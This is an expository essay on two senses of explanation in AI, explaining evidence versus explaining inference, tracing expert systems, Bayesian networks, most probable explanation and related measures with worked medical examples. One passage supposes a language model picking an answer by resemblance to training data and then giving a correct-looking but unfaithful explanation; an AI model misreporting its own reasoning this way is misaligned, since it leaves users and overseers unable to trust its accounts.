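# Explaining outputs and explaining inference processes, from expert systems to modern AI

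## Two things called an explanation

Researchers who build reasoning systems use "explanation" to mean either a hypothesis about the world that accounts for an observation or a description of how a person or program reached a conclusion. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, a survey of explanation in knowledge-based systems, illustrated the difference with a dog that comes into the house soaking wet. "It is raining outside" explains why the dog is wet, but not how the owner, who has not looked out of the window, concluded that it is raining. To explain that, the owner would have to describe their reasoning: the dog was dry an hour ago, rain is the usual cause of wet dogs, and nobody had the hose out.

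Southwick called the hypothesis about rain a scientific explanation and the account of the owner's thinking a procedural or reasoning explanation. Plainer names are *evidence explanation* and *process explanation*. Each has its own *explanandum*, the thing that needs explaining. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), a paper on the philosophy of explainable AI, treats explanations as answers to why-questions. The first question here is why the dog is wet. The second is why the owner believes that it is raining, and the state of the weather does not explain that belief.

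### Expert systems, abduction and Bayesian networks

The distinction began to matter in practice in the 1970s with *expert systems*, programs that apply encoded expert knowledge using a general reasoning procedure. Many people regard MYCIN, developed at Stanford, as the first expert system. It advised physicians on diagnosing and treating infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the project's book, divides such a program into two main parts. The *knowledge base* holds facts and associations about a subject, in MYCIN's case mostly as if-then rules. The *inference engine* is the procedure that applies those rules to a new case.

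An inference engine can run in either direction. Suppose a program has two rules: if it is raining, the garden is wet; if the garden is wet, the dog comes in wet. In *forward chaining*, the program starts from the data. Given that it is raining, it derives that the garden is wet, and then that the dog will come in wet. In *backward chaining*, it starts from a goal. To determine whether the dog will come in wet, it finds the rule with that conclusion, which requires a wet garden, then finds the rule for wet gardens, which requires rain, and prompts the user to say whether it is raining. MYCIN mostly chained backward, so it gathered much of its evidence by prompting the physician. It also kept a *rule trace*, a record of the rules it had applied or tried, which it could use to explain, when a physician asked, why it was requesting a finding or how it had reached a conclusion.

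Chaining through these two rules is deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The owner of the wet dog has to reason the other way, from the finding to the hypothesis that would best explain it, which is called *abduction*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) distinguishes two senses of the word. The older sense, which goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, concerns how people come up with hypotheses. The sense now usual concerns how explanatory success supports a hypothesis, and philosophers also call this inference to the best explanation. An abductive conclusion goes beyond its premises, so it can be false even when all of them are true, and a further premise can undo it. An owner who learns that the neighbour was watering the lawn may have to give up the hypothesis that it rained. Physicians also tend to settle on the hypothesis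 that best explains the patient's symptoms.

Southwick used a small logical example to show that one knowledge base can support both kinds of explanation. He used letters, but the rules about the dog have the same form. Suppose the knowledge base contains the two rules and the fact that it is raining, which together imply that the dog is wet. If we treat the wet dog as an observation that needs a cause, the rain is a hypothesis that explains it. If we ask how the program concluded that the dog is wet, the answer is a proof: it is raining, rain wets the garden, and a wet garden wets the dog. Both answers mention the rain, which is probably one reason people confuse them, but the rain is the cause of the wet dog in the evidence explanation and a premise the program used in the process explanation.

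Rules like these deal poorly with conclusions that are a matter of degree, and in the 1980s *Bayesian networks* offered a better-founded way to handle them. A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are variables, such as "infection" or "fever", and whose arrows never form a loop. Each variable carries a table of probabilities for its values, conditional on the values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The product of these conditional probabilities gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

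P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

*A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) defines a *finding* as information that gives the value of one variable with certainty, for instance that the patient has a fever. The *evidence* is the set of all findings. Each remaining variable has a prior probability before any findings, and Bayes' theorem updates it to a posterior probability given the evidence.

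### An ambiguous word in early systems

Suermondt and Cooper, in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, remarked that "explanation" had traditionally been ambiguous in automated reasoning. In some expert systems, especially goal-directed ones like MYCIN, it meant the immediate goal for which the program requested a finding. A physician who asked why the program needed a certain laboratory result would learn which conclusion it was trying to establish. In some forward-chaining systems, "explanation" meant the diagnosis itself, because the diagnosis explained the patient's observed features.

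Both uses appear in one chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. It describes DENDRAL, an older Stanford program for organic chemistry, as constructing explanations of data about an unknown compound. It also describes a part of MYCIN that explains the reasoning of the rest of MYCIN.

The program ABEL gave both kinds of explanation. It dealt with disturbances in the acidity and salts of a patient's blood, and Suermondt and Cooper note that its explanations included the findings, the conclusion, and the mechanism and intermediate steps linking them. Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz designed ABEL in reaction to earlier programs that essentially interpreted a patient's illness as a ranked list of possible diseases (*Causal Understanding of Patient Illness in Medical Diagnosis*, 1981). ABEL built what they called a patient-specific model, a network of causes and effects meant to account for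 the findings at several levels of detail. In their worked example, the patient's blood is too acidic and too low in potassium. A metabolic disturbance accounts for the acidity but not the low potassium, so ABEL marks the potassium loss as unaccounted for. Diarrhoea accounts for this loss because it drains potassium through the gut.

The resulting network is an evidence explanation, and it competes with networks built on other disturbances. ABEL also based the English text explaining its understanding of the case on this network. The two kinds of explanation could share one structure because so much of ABEL's reasoning consisted of building a causal account. But the finished network does not record the whole search. For the blood values in the example, ABEL first generated four possible disturbances, or combinations of them, and discarded two before it built any network. The discarded two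 do not appear in the network for the metabolic disturbance.

### Evidence, model and reasoning

Lacave and Díez sorted explanation methods into three groups by what they explain. They had Bayesian networks in mind but thought the division applied to any expert system.

*Explanation of evidence* determines which values of the unobserved variables account for the findings. This is abduction, and it usually produces the most probable explanation (MPE), which is the most probable assignment of values to all unobserved variables given the findings. In medicine this amounts to a diagnosis. *Explanation of the model* displays what is in the knowledge base, whether or not there is a patient. Experts use it to find errors in a network while building it, and students can use it to learn about the domain. *Explanation of reasoning* covers what results the system obtained and how, why it did not reach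 a result that the user expected, and what it would have concluded from different findings. Lacave and Díez wanted the system to show its steps even when the answer is right, because bad reasoning can lead to a correct solution by accident.

Later papers have kept the division. *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks* (Nielsen and Pellet, 2012) and *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014) both restate it before turning to explanation of evidence alone. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) applies it to explainable AI, the field concerned with making the results of AI systems understandable. It also adds explanation of decisions, which covers whether the user knows enough to act and, if not, what else to find out. Explanation of evidence has had less attention in explainable AI at large. *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (Hoffman,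 Clancey and Mueller, 2020) observes that current discussions in the field do not much consider abduction.

Lacave and Díez use "justify" in two ways, saying both that a hypothesis justifies the evidence and that an account of reasoning justifies a result. In a narrower and more useful sense, a *justification* is the reason a rule or step is sound, as distinct from the fact that the system used it. In Southwick's car repair example, a program diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead engine. It can give a process explanation by reporting that the engine spluttered and that it has a rule linking spluttering to the filter. The justification is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, but the program can apply the rule without any record of this.

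People now often speak of explaining an AI system's output in another sense. According to *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), the vast majority of techniques and discussions take an explanation to concern how a system uses the attributes it observes to produce its current answer. Its example is the saliency map, which marks the regions of an image that mattered to a classification. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, describes a method that reports which components of an input were responsible for its classification, and to what degree. The idea is older than the current field. Suermondt and Cooper mention GLADYS, a Glasgow system for dyspepsia from the 1980s, which showed users a table of the factors that contributed to its conclusion and those that conflicted with it.

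*Output attribution* identifies which inputs a system's output depends on, with no claim about the steps in between. It is not a process explanation, though it is easily mistaken for one. Lacave and Díez's category of reasoning includes a closely related question, what the system would have concluded from other findings. Anyone who can run the system can answer that question by changing an input and watching the output, without knowing how the system works inside. Output attribution is not an evidence explanation either, since a saliency map can mark a shadow on a chest X-ray without naming anything that might have cast it.

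### The fever case

An invented example shows the difference between these notions. Infections A and B occur independently, A in one patient in ten and B in one in a hundred. A causes fever with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.9, also independently, and nothing else causes fever. A test for B is positive with probability 0.9 if B is present and 0.05 if it is not. A patient has a fever and a positive test.

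As a Bayesian network the case has four nodes, with arrows from A and B to fever and from B to the test. A patient with both infections escapes fever only if neither causes it, which has probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the probability of fever with both is 0.96. (Specialists call this way of combining independent causes a noisy OR.) The effect of the fever on B then follows from Bayes' theorem:

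P(B and fever) = 0.01 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.96) = 0.00906

P(no B and fever) = 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0594

P(B | fever) = 0.00906 / (0.00906 + 0.0594) = 0.132

The positive test multiplies 0.00906 by 0.9 and 0.0594 by 0.05, which gives 0.00815 and 0.00297. Dividing 0.00815 by the sum of the two gives B a probability of 0.733, up from 0.132 with the fever alone and 0.01 before either finding.

The fever raises the probability of infection A from 0.10 to 0.882, and the test result then lowers it to 0.345, even though the test has no direct connection with A. B is now a likely cause of the fever, so A is less needed to explain it. This pattern is called *explaining away*. Derks and de Waal illustrate it with two lung diseases. Observing that a patient has tuberculosis or cancer raises the probability of each, and learning that it is tuberculosis then lowers the probability of cancer.

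Someone looking at the system's answer of 73% for B could ask for any of the following.

| What the user wants | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Evidence explanation | B caused the fever and the positive test. |
| Account of the inference | The fever raised B from 1% to 13%, and the test raised it to 73%. |
| Output attribution | Without the test the answer would have been 13%; without the fever, 15%. |
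| Justification of the step from the test | A positive result is 18 times as likely with B as without it. |

The evidence explanation is a claim about the patient, and it may be false. If B is absent, A must have caused the fever, since nothing else causes it, and the test result must be a false positive. The network gives that combination a probability of 0.267. Even if that combination is true, the account of the inference is still correct, because the fever and the test moved the probabilities as described whatever the patient had.

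Programs can generate accounts of this sort. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) gives a sample explanation in which an abnormal X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" much more likely, and this, together with the absence of tuberculosis, makes lung cancer much more likely.

It is not obvious how far such an account describes the process. If the test result had come in before the fever, B would have gone from 0.01 to 0.154 and then to 0.733. The account would have been different, but the evidence explanation and the attribution would have stayed the same. A program might also take in both findings at once and never compute the 13%. "The fever raised B to 13%" would then be a true statement about probabilities, but it would not describe a step the program took.

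An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the system actually did, and *plausible* if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. A physician would probably find the story of the fever and then the test plausible whichever way the program ran. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* similarly distinguishes introspective explanations, which are based on the system's underlying decision process, from post-hoc rationalisations, which an outside observer could also have produced. It warns that users may be unable to tell which kind they have.

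An engineer can at least check the fever network's code, but a language model is harder to check. Given the same patient, it may write intermediate text, called a *chain of thought*, before its answer, and a user can ask it for an explanation afterwards. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the later explanation comes from a separate computation, run once the answer is already in place, and that nothing guarantees this computation is connected to whatever caused the answer. The model could choose B because the case resembled an exercise in its training data, then explain, with correct figures, that the fever raised the probability of B to 13% and the test raised it to 73%.

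## Why a fact holds and why a system believes it

Whether a patient has infection B and whether a program believes that the patient has it are separate facts, and each can have its own explanation. The argument that these explanations can differ is short:

1. To explain a fact, we cite its causes.
2. To explain a belief, we cite what led the believer to it.
3. A symptom can lead someone to believe in a disease without causing the disease.
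4. So a good explanation of the belief can be a bad explanation of the fact.

In *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, Chajewska and Halpern (1997) illustrated this with wet grass. Someone may believe that it rained last night because the grass was wet in the morning. But if we can see that it is raining and want to know why, the wet grass is no answer, because wet grass does not cause rain. In their medical example, a doctor tells Bob that David has a certain disease, and Bob asks for an explanation. Mentioning David's symptom would not help, because the symptom did not cause the disease. It would have been a good answer if Bob had asked why the doctor believed that David had the disease.

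Chajewska and Halpern regard all explanations as causal, so for them the first two premises apply one principle to two different things. Noticing the wet grass is also a cause, but of a belief about rain rather than of the rain itself. "Explain" means the same thing in both cases, and the explanations differ because rain and a belief about rain have different causes.

Not everyone accepts the first premise. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, whose theory they criticise, held roughly that X explains E if learning X would have made E more probable to someone who did not yet know E. By that definition David's symptom does explain his disease, though Gärdenfors would not call the explanation causal. Chajewska and Halpern replied that Bob would not accept it as an explanation at all. They seem to be right, and a line of algebra shows why a rise in probability cannot tell a symptom from a cause:

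P(E | X) / P(E) = P(E and X) / (P(E) × P(X)) = P(X | E) / P(X)

If X makes E more probable, then E makes X more probable by the same factor. In the fever case, the fever and infection B each make the other about 13 times as likely. Determining which one causes the other therefore requires other information.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* reports that philosophers disagree considerably about whether all explanations are causal. The argument does not require all explanations to be causal, only that an effect does not explain its own cause.

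### An older distinction

Southwick used the wet dog example to draw much the same distinction six years before Chajewska and Halpern wrote that nobody seemed to have discussed it. Southwick also pointed out that a person who has a hypothesis may still need an explanation of how someone arrived at it.

The philosopher Carl Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), which Chajewska and Halpern cite, had also separated two kinds of why-question. An explanation-seeking question assumes that something is so and asks why. A reason-seeking or "epistemic" question asks for grounds to believe it. If a forecaster predicts that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and someone asks why it should, they want evidence, because the hurricane has not veered yet and there is nothing to explain.

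Aristotle had drawn a similar distinction more than two thousand years earlier, in *Posterior Analytics*, using two deductions about the planets. The first starts from the observation that the planets do not twinkle. Whatever does not twinkle is near, so the planets are near. The second starts from their nearness. Whatever is near does not twinkle, so the planets do not twinkle. Both deductions are valid, but the planets' light is steady because they are near. The first deduction therefore proves only the fact, while the second gives the reason why, or "the reasoned fact" in Mure's translation. People often have to reason from the effect because they know it better than the cause. Anyone can see whether a planet twinkles, for example. Similarly, Aristotle said we can infer that the moon is a sphere from the way it waxes, although its spherical shape causes it to wax that way.

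Still, Hempel's reason-seeking question and Aristotle's proof of the fact both concern the grounds for a belief rather than its causes. A person can have good grounds for a belief but hold it for some other reason. The owner of the wet dog may have a weather report that is excellent evidence of rain, but believe it is raining only because the dog came in wet. The report is then a ground for the belief but does not explain why the owner holds it. Chajewska and Halpern wanted the causes of a particular agent's belief, and Southwick was the only one of these three predecessors who had clearly asked for them.

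### Explanation and prediction

Hempel distinguished the two questions, but he also thought that their answers were closely related. In his *deductive-nomological* model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), to explain an event is to deduce it from particular facts and general laws:

C₁, …, Cₖ, L₁, …, Lᵣ ⊢ E

The Cs are the facts, the Ls are the laws, E is a statement of the event, and the symbol before E means that E follows from the rest. Hempel took an example from John Dewey, who had lifted some glasses out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, and then shrank back. The glasses had trapped cool air, which expanded as the hot glass warmed it and pushed the soap film outward. When the glasses cooled, the air contracted. The facts include the temperatures and the puddle of soapy water on the plate, and the laws include those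 on how gases expand.

Anyone who knew all this beforehand could have predicted the bubbles by the same deduction. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, therefore gave deductive explanation and deductive prediction the same structure, an idea known as the *symmetry thesis*. According to this thesis, any adequate explanation of an event would also have been good grounds for expecting it, and any good deductive prediction explains the event once it has happened. Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, presented the thesis as a consequence of the view that explanations are inferences. The thesis threatens the argument about facts and beliefs because, if it were true, anyone who believed something on the basis of a sound deduction from laws could automatically explain it.

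The flagpole is a well-known counterexample. When the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ. If the pole is 10 metres high and the sun is at 30 degrees, the shadow is 17.3 metres long, and the height of the pole explains why. We can also calculate the height from the shadow, since h = s × tan θ. This calculation uses the same laws about light and meets Hempel's conditions just as well, but the length of the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. The usual diagnosis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. The calculation does explain why a surveyor who had measured the shadow would believe that the pole is 10 metres high.

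Chajewska and Halpern made a similar point with a barometer. People accept "70% of those who work with asbestos develop lung cancer" as part of an explanation of a worker's cancer, but not "70% of the time that the barometer falls there is a storm" as an explanation of a storm. Although the two statistics have the same form and the same number, people assume that asbestos causes cancer and do not think that barometers cause storms.

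Salmon noted that inference and explanation also differ in how they relate to time. From a newspaper report of an accident, readers can work out many details that nobody could have predicted an hour earlier. The report gives them good grounds for believing those details, but it is not why the accident happened, even if it states the explanation. We can often infer more about the past than about the future, because we have diaries, fossils and tree rings from the past and nothing comparable from the future, whereas explanations go from earlier causes to later effects.

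Salmon also rejected the other half of the thesis, using the example of leukaemia among military personnel who watched an atomic bomb test at close range in 1957. Each had well under a 1% chance of developing the disease, but that was markedly higher than the general population's, and Salmon thought that the exposure explained the cases that occurred. Yet knowing only that a man had been at the test would have given no good reason to believe that he would get leukaemia. If Salmon is right, information can explain a fact without being good grounds for believing it, or the reverse.

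Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, disagreed about low probabilities, holding that nothing explains a smoker's cancer well while the chance of cancer remains below one half. But he did not think this was because explanations are inferences. An inference makes a doubtful conclusion safer to assert, whereas people who ask for an explanation already take the explanandum to be true. The surer they are of it, the less they need to infer it. Mellor allowed for a few exceptions, such as a trial in which the defendant's obvious motive helps to establish guilt.

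His point also shows that we can ask why a program believes the patient has infection B even when the diagnosis is wrong, whereas asking why the patient has infection B assumes that the patient has it. A wrong belief still has causes, and anyone who wants to correct the program will need to find them.

### A causal graph for beliefs

Chajewska and Halpern sketched a way to turn a causal network about the world into a network about an agent's beliefs. If low air pressure causes both storms and falling barometers, for example, the causal network has an arrow from low pressure to each.

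To convert it, we first relabel the nodes, so that "storm" becomes "the agent believes that there is a storm". We then link any two causes that share an effect, a step called *moralising* because it marries the parents of the effect. Here there is only one cause, so this adds no links. But in a graph where rain and a neighbour's hose can both wet the garden, it would link the rain and the hose, because either can explain away the other. Next we remove the arrowheads, which leaves a *Markov network*, an undirected graph that shows which beliefs bear directly on each other. Finally we add the outside causes that prompt the agent's beliefs, such as a look at the barometer or a doctor's report. An explanation of a belief is then a part of this network that contains no loops, together with the relevant outside causes.

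The arrowheads must be removed because beliefs can influence each other in either direction, even though the facts have only one causal order. A sailor who sees the barometer fall may come to believe that a storm is coming, and someone caught in a storm may come to believe that the barometer at home has fallen.

In any particular case, though, one belief led to another, and the undirected graph does not show which came first. The outside causes supply some of the missing direction. If an agent has observed only the barometer, its other beliefs in the graph must have followed from that observation, first low pressure and then the storm. With two observations, the direction can be unclear. Suppose one agent sees the barometer fall, concludes that the pressure is low, and later hears thunder. Another hears the thunder, concludes that the pressure is low, and later looks at the barometer. Both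 end up with the same graph, observations and beliefs, but the first concluded that the pressure was low from the barometer and the second from the thunder. To tell the two cases apart, we need the history of the run, meaning what the agent observed and concluded, and in what order.

The way a belief was reached may not even follow the graph. A sailor might go straight from the barometer to the storm by a rule of thumb, without thinking about air pressure. A program might never compute a separate figure for the pressure, just as it could skip the 13% in the fever case. The construction gives the routes by which evidence could properly have affected a belief. That may be enough for a user who wants to see that a conclusion makes sense, which was part of Chajewska and Halpern's aim. But a process explanation has to give the route the system actually took.

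### When comparing explanations is the reasoning

The distinction is harder to maintain for a system that reasons by inference to the best explanation. Harman discusses this reasoning in people and AI systems in *Competition for Evidential Support* (1989). In his example, a detective called Dan investigates the death of a man called Albert. The evidence includes the colour of the skin, bruises, broken glass and a piece of string. Dan considers whether somebody strangled or poisoned Albert, and accepts the hypothesis that best explains the evidence.

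People who consider inference to the best explanation a distinct form of inference think that we first compare how well rival hypotheses explain the evidence, and that how probable we judge each one to be depends on this comparison. Harman did not regard such inference as an indirect way of calculating probabilities.

Now suppose Dan settles on poison. If we ask him what accounts for the evidence, he will describe a poisoning. If we ask how he reached his conclusion, he will say that a poisoning accounts for the skin and the broken glass better than a strangling does. He reasons by comparing explanations of the evidence, so one could object that there is no separate process left to explain. ABEL, a real program that built rival causal accounts of a patient's blood values, comes close to this. The two explanations can also coincide when we observe the cause directly. Aristotle remarked that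 if we stood on the moon during a lunar eclipse, we would not have to ask whether there was an eclipse or why, because we would see the earth blocking the light. The earth's position would explain both the eclipse and our belief in it.

The objection does not apply to a program that gets its probabilities directly from Bayes' theorem, as in the fever case, because such a program does not need to compare complete explanations. For systems that do compare them, the objection is right that the content overlaps, since a full account of Dan's reasoning has to include the poisoning hypothesis and what it explains. But the account also has to include the hypotheses he rejected, and Harman's main concern was how a reasoner determines which hypotheses are rivals.

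Dan would normally treat poisoning as a rival of strangling, but not of the hypothesis that Albert died because his heart stopped, since that may be how the poison worked. Rivals do not have to contradict each other, since someone could have poisoned Albert and then strangled him. Harman argued that we also cannot define rivals as hypotheses that are unlikely to be true together, because on this view we need the comparison before we can judge what is likely. He suggested that two hypotheses might compete if using one to fill in the details of the other would turn it into a different explanation, but admitted that he could not say exactly when that happens.

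A process explanation has to show which alternatives a program evaluated. One program might compare poisoning with strangling and rank poisoning higher, while another might never evaluate strangling. The evidence explanation would be the same for both, so a user would need the process explanation to find out that the second program had left out an obvious possibility.

Why a fact holds is also still a different question from why someone believes it. Mellor described prehistorians who infer something about the distant past because it would best explain an artefact. What they infer, if true, explains the artefact, but the premise that it would be the best explanation had no part in making the artefact. Similarly, if Dan is right, poison killed Albert. Dan believes this because poisoning explains the evidence better than strangling does, but that comparison had no part in Albert's death.

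Each explanation can also be wrong when the other is right. Dan might compare the hypotheses carefully and choose poison when somebody had strangled Albert and left hardly any marks. Or he might be right about the poison, but have decided on it as soon as he recognised a suspect with a history of poisoning people, and only written up the comparison afterwards. A second post-mortem could show that Dan was wrong about the poison, but not that he had never made the comparison.

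## Explaining the evidence by a hypothesis

A patient with several findings may have several diseases, so a program that looks for an evidence explanation has to compare combinations of diseases as well as single ones. INTERNIST-1, which Jack Myers, Harry Pople and Randolph Miller developed at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, did this for general internal medicine. Its knowledge base held profiles of more than 500 diseases, each listing the findings that go with the disease. A candidate disease gained points for the findings it would explain. It lost points for expected findings the patient did not have and for important findings it left unexplained. Once the program had settled on a disease, it set aside the findings that disease explained and repeated the process with the rest.

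The program treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. If together they explained more, the patient might well have both. This rule is a workable answer to Harman's question about which hypotheses compete, at least where a disease "explains" a finding only in the sense that its profile lists that finding.

Choosing diseases one at a time has a drawback, since an early mistake can distort everything that follows. In the early 1980s James Reggia and colleagues instead treated diagnosis as *set covering*, which considers whole sets of diseases at once. If F is the set of the patient's findings, a set of diseases D covers F when the diseases in D can between them cause every finding:

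F ⊆ effects(D)

An explanation is then a cover with as few diseases as possible. In the fever case, the smallest cover for a fever and a positive test is infection B alone, because B can cause both. If the fever is the only finding, A alone and B alone are equally small covers, so set covering does not rank A above B, even though A is ten times as common.

### The most probable explanation

Probabilities can break such ties. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1987), in *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs*, wrote the most probable explanation (MPE) of some evidence e as the complete assignment w* for which

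P(w* | e) = max P(w | e)

where the maximum is over every assignment w that agrees with the evidence. In the fever case, we can find it by listing the possible combinations of infections. The patient must have at least one, since nothing else causes fever.

| Infections | Probability given fever | Probability given fever and positive test |
|---|---|---|
| A without B | 0.868 | 0.267 |
| B without A | 0.118 | 0.655 |
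| Both | 0.014 | 0.078 |

With the fever alone, the MPE is "A without B". The positive test changes it to "B without A".

The probability of B given both findings, 0.733, is the sum of the last two numbers in the right-hand column. The MPE depends on the largest number in the column rather than on a sum. Pearl showed that an algorithm for computing the probabilities of single variables finds the MPE if it takes maximums instead of sums. Each node sends its neighbours a summary of the best way to fill in the part of the network behind it, and these partial answers combine into the best overall answer. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the network if there is only one path between any two nodes, but it can grow exponentially in networks with loops.

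Taking the most probable value of each variable separately is simpler, but it can give a bad explanation. In one of Pearl's examples, a circuit gives no output, and the fault must lie in input 1, input 3 or both. Before the failure, input 1 had a 45% chance of being faulty and input 3 a 40% chance. Afterwards the chances are 67% and 60%, so each input is probably faulty. But the probability that both are faulty is only 26.8%, compared with 40.3% for input 1 alone and 32.8% for input 3 alone. Taking the inputs one at a time therefore gives the least probable of the three explanations.

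The MPE can also differ from the smallest cover. Pearl worked through a case, adapted from Peng and Reggia, with four possible diseases and four possible symptoms. The patient has symptoms 1 and 3 but not 2 or 4. Disease D1 can cause both of the symptoms present, so it covers them alone. But it is rare, with a prior probability of 0.01, and causes symptom 1 in only a fifth of cases. D2 can cause symptom 1 and D3 can cause symptom 3. Their prior probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, and each produces its symptom 90% of the time. Multiplying the prior probabilities by the chances of the symptoms being present or absent as observed gives:

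P(D1 alone, and the findings) = 0.00576 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.00083

P(D2 and D3 alone, and the findings) = 0.01584 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.0072

The first number in each product is the probability of having exactly those diseases. In this example, the two-disease explanation is almost nine times as probable as the one-disease explanation, so a physician who preferred the smallest cover would probably be wrong.

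### How the most probable explanation fails

Pearl himself described a case in which the most probable explanation (MPE) is absurd. A man learns from a medical test that he has an 80% chance of being healthy and a 20% chance of having a fatal disease. He then imagines what he might do if he is healthy. In Chajewska and Halpern's version, he thinks of eight equally likely holidays. Good health combined with any particular holiday has a probability of only 0.8 / 8 = 0.1, so the fatal disease, at 0.2, becomes the most probable explanation, even though he has learned nothing new about his health. Pearl's own version has ten plans at 8% each.

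The MPE is the single most probable complete assignment. Adding the holidays to the network changes it by splitting "healthy" into eight less probable assignments while leaving "fatal disease" as one. The probability of being healthy does not change, because the eight assignments still add up to 0.8.

Pearl proposed keeping only the ancestors of the findings, which are the variables from which arrows lead, directly or through other variables, to a finding. This removes the holidays, which do not cause the man's symptoms, but keeps finer distinctions among the causes themselves. Suppose infection B comes in three equally common strains that produce the same symptoms and test results. The probability of "B without A" then splits into three parts of 0.218 each, and "A without B", at 0.267, becomes the MPE, although again nothing about the patient has changed.

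In Pearl's view, whether to distinguish the strains depends on what the explanation is for. If the strains need very different treatments and a mistake could be devastating, the program should treat them as separate hypotheses. If the treatments are nearly the same, it should first decide between A and B. This is sensible advice, but it requires the person who builds the network to make part of the diagnostic judgement in advance.

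If we tried to avoid the problem by letting the program answer simply "B", without mentioning A or the strains, ranking answers by probability would favor the least specific ones, because a less specific hypothesis is always at least as probable as a more specific one. In the fever case, "The patient has A or B" has a probability of 1 but is useless as a diagnosis.

A high probability also does not guarantee that a hypothesis accounts for the evidence. In an example from Chajewska and Halpern, a bag holds 100 coins. Ninety-nine land heads 90% of the time and one lands tails 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it, and gets a tail:

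P(tail) = 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108

P(heads-biased | tail) = 0.099 / 0.108 = 0.917

After the coin lands tails, the most probable hypothesis is still that it is biased towards heads. This is the right guess about the coin, but it hardly explains the tail. The tail is evidence against the hypothesis, lowering its probability from 0.99 to about 0.92.

The MPE is still reasonable for some purposes. Pearl defended it for cases where the best hypothesis is much more probable than the next, and for cases where someone must choose and all mistakes are equally bad. For example, it is reasonable for a technician repairing a circuit to test or replace the part most likely to be at fault.

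### Measuring how much a hypothesis explains

Solomon Shimony tried to keep the ranking by probability but leave out irrelevant variables. His *partial explanations*, from 1991, assign values only to the findings and their relevant ancestors. Roughly, an ancestor V is irrelevant to a finding if it makes no difference once we know the values x of the other ancestors:

P(finding | x, v) = P(finding | x) for every value v of V

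However, even a tiny difference in probability counts. In a patient with B, infection A raises the chance of fever from 0.90 to 0.96, so a partial explanation of the fever still has to include whether the patient has A. Shimony later allowed a program to ignore small differences, but someone then has to decide how small a difference to ignore, and *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* objects that such settings can be rather arbitrary.

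Gärdenfors's theory suggests a different approach, which is to rank hypotheses by how much they raise the probability of the explanandum. He called this *explanatory power* and measured it as a difference between two probabilities. Chajewska and Halpern preferred a ratio, because raising a probability from 0.000001 to 0.01 is far more impressive than raising it from 0.500001 to 0.51:

EP(X, E) = P(E | X) / P(E)

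These probabilities are from before anyone learned E, since afterwards E is certain and nothing can make it more probable. The tails-biased coin has an explanatory power of 0.9 / 0.108 = 8.3. The heads-biased coin has an explanatory power of 0.93, and any value below 1 means that the hypothesis makes E less probable.

Explanatory power ignores the prior probability of the hypothesis, so adding causes to a hypothesis can raise its power. In the fever case, "A and B" has slightly higher power than "B" because a second infection makes fever a little more certain. Irrelevant additions do not lower the power, so "B, and the patient's neighbour has a cat" has exactly the same power as "B".

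Multiplying explanatory power by the prior probability of the hypothesis does not help, because the result is the posterior probability again. Chajewska and Halpern therefore kept the two numbers separate. On their ordering, X₁ is at least as good an explanation as X₂ if

EP(X₁, E) ≥ EP(X₂, E) and P(X₁) ≥ P(X₂)

Adding the cat to an explanation now makes it worse, because it lowers the prior without adding any power. But if one hypothesis has more power and the other a higher prior, neither is better. This is true of the two kinds of coin, and of a sheltered patch of wet lawn, which we could explain by rain or by rain and strong wind. Chajewska and Halpern thought that a useful system might show both explanations and let the user choose, though they admitted that their ordering left too many pairs undecided.

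*Most Relevant Explanation* (MRE) combines the two considerations in one number. It allows a hypothesis x to mention any of the variables of interest and leave out the others, and selects the one with the highest *generalised Bayes factor*:

GBF(x; e) = P(e | x) / P(e | not x)

This compares how well x predicts the evidence with how well its alternatives do, taken together. It also equals the odds of x after the evidence divided by the odds before:

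GBF(x; e) = [P(x | e) / P(not x | e)] / [P(x) / P(not x)]

The fever and the positive test have a joint probability of 0.8154 if infection B is present and 0.003 if it is not, so the factor for B is about 272. The measures rank the hypotheses in the fever case as follows.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | Explanatory power | Generalised Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.010 | 0.733 | 73.3 | 272 |
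| B without A | 0.009 | 0.655 | 72.8 | 209 |
| A and B | 0.001 | 0.078 | 77.7 | 84 |
| A | 0.100 | 0.345 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| A without B | 0.099 | 0.267 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

The two-number ordering ranks "B" above "B without A", but does not rank "B", "A and B" and "A" relative to each other. MRE selects "B", which is probably the explanation a physician would give.

*Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* also gives a test for whether adding a further detail y to an explanation x is worthwhile. It is worthwhile only if

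P(e | y, x) / P(e | not y, x) > P(not x) / P(not x | e)

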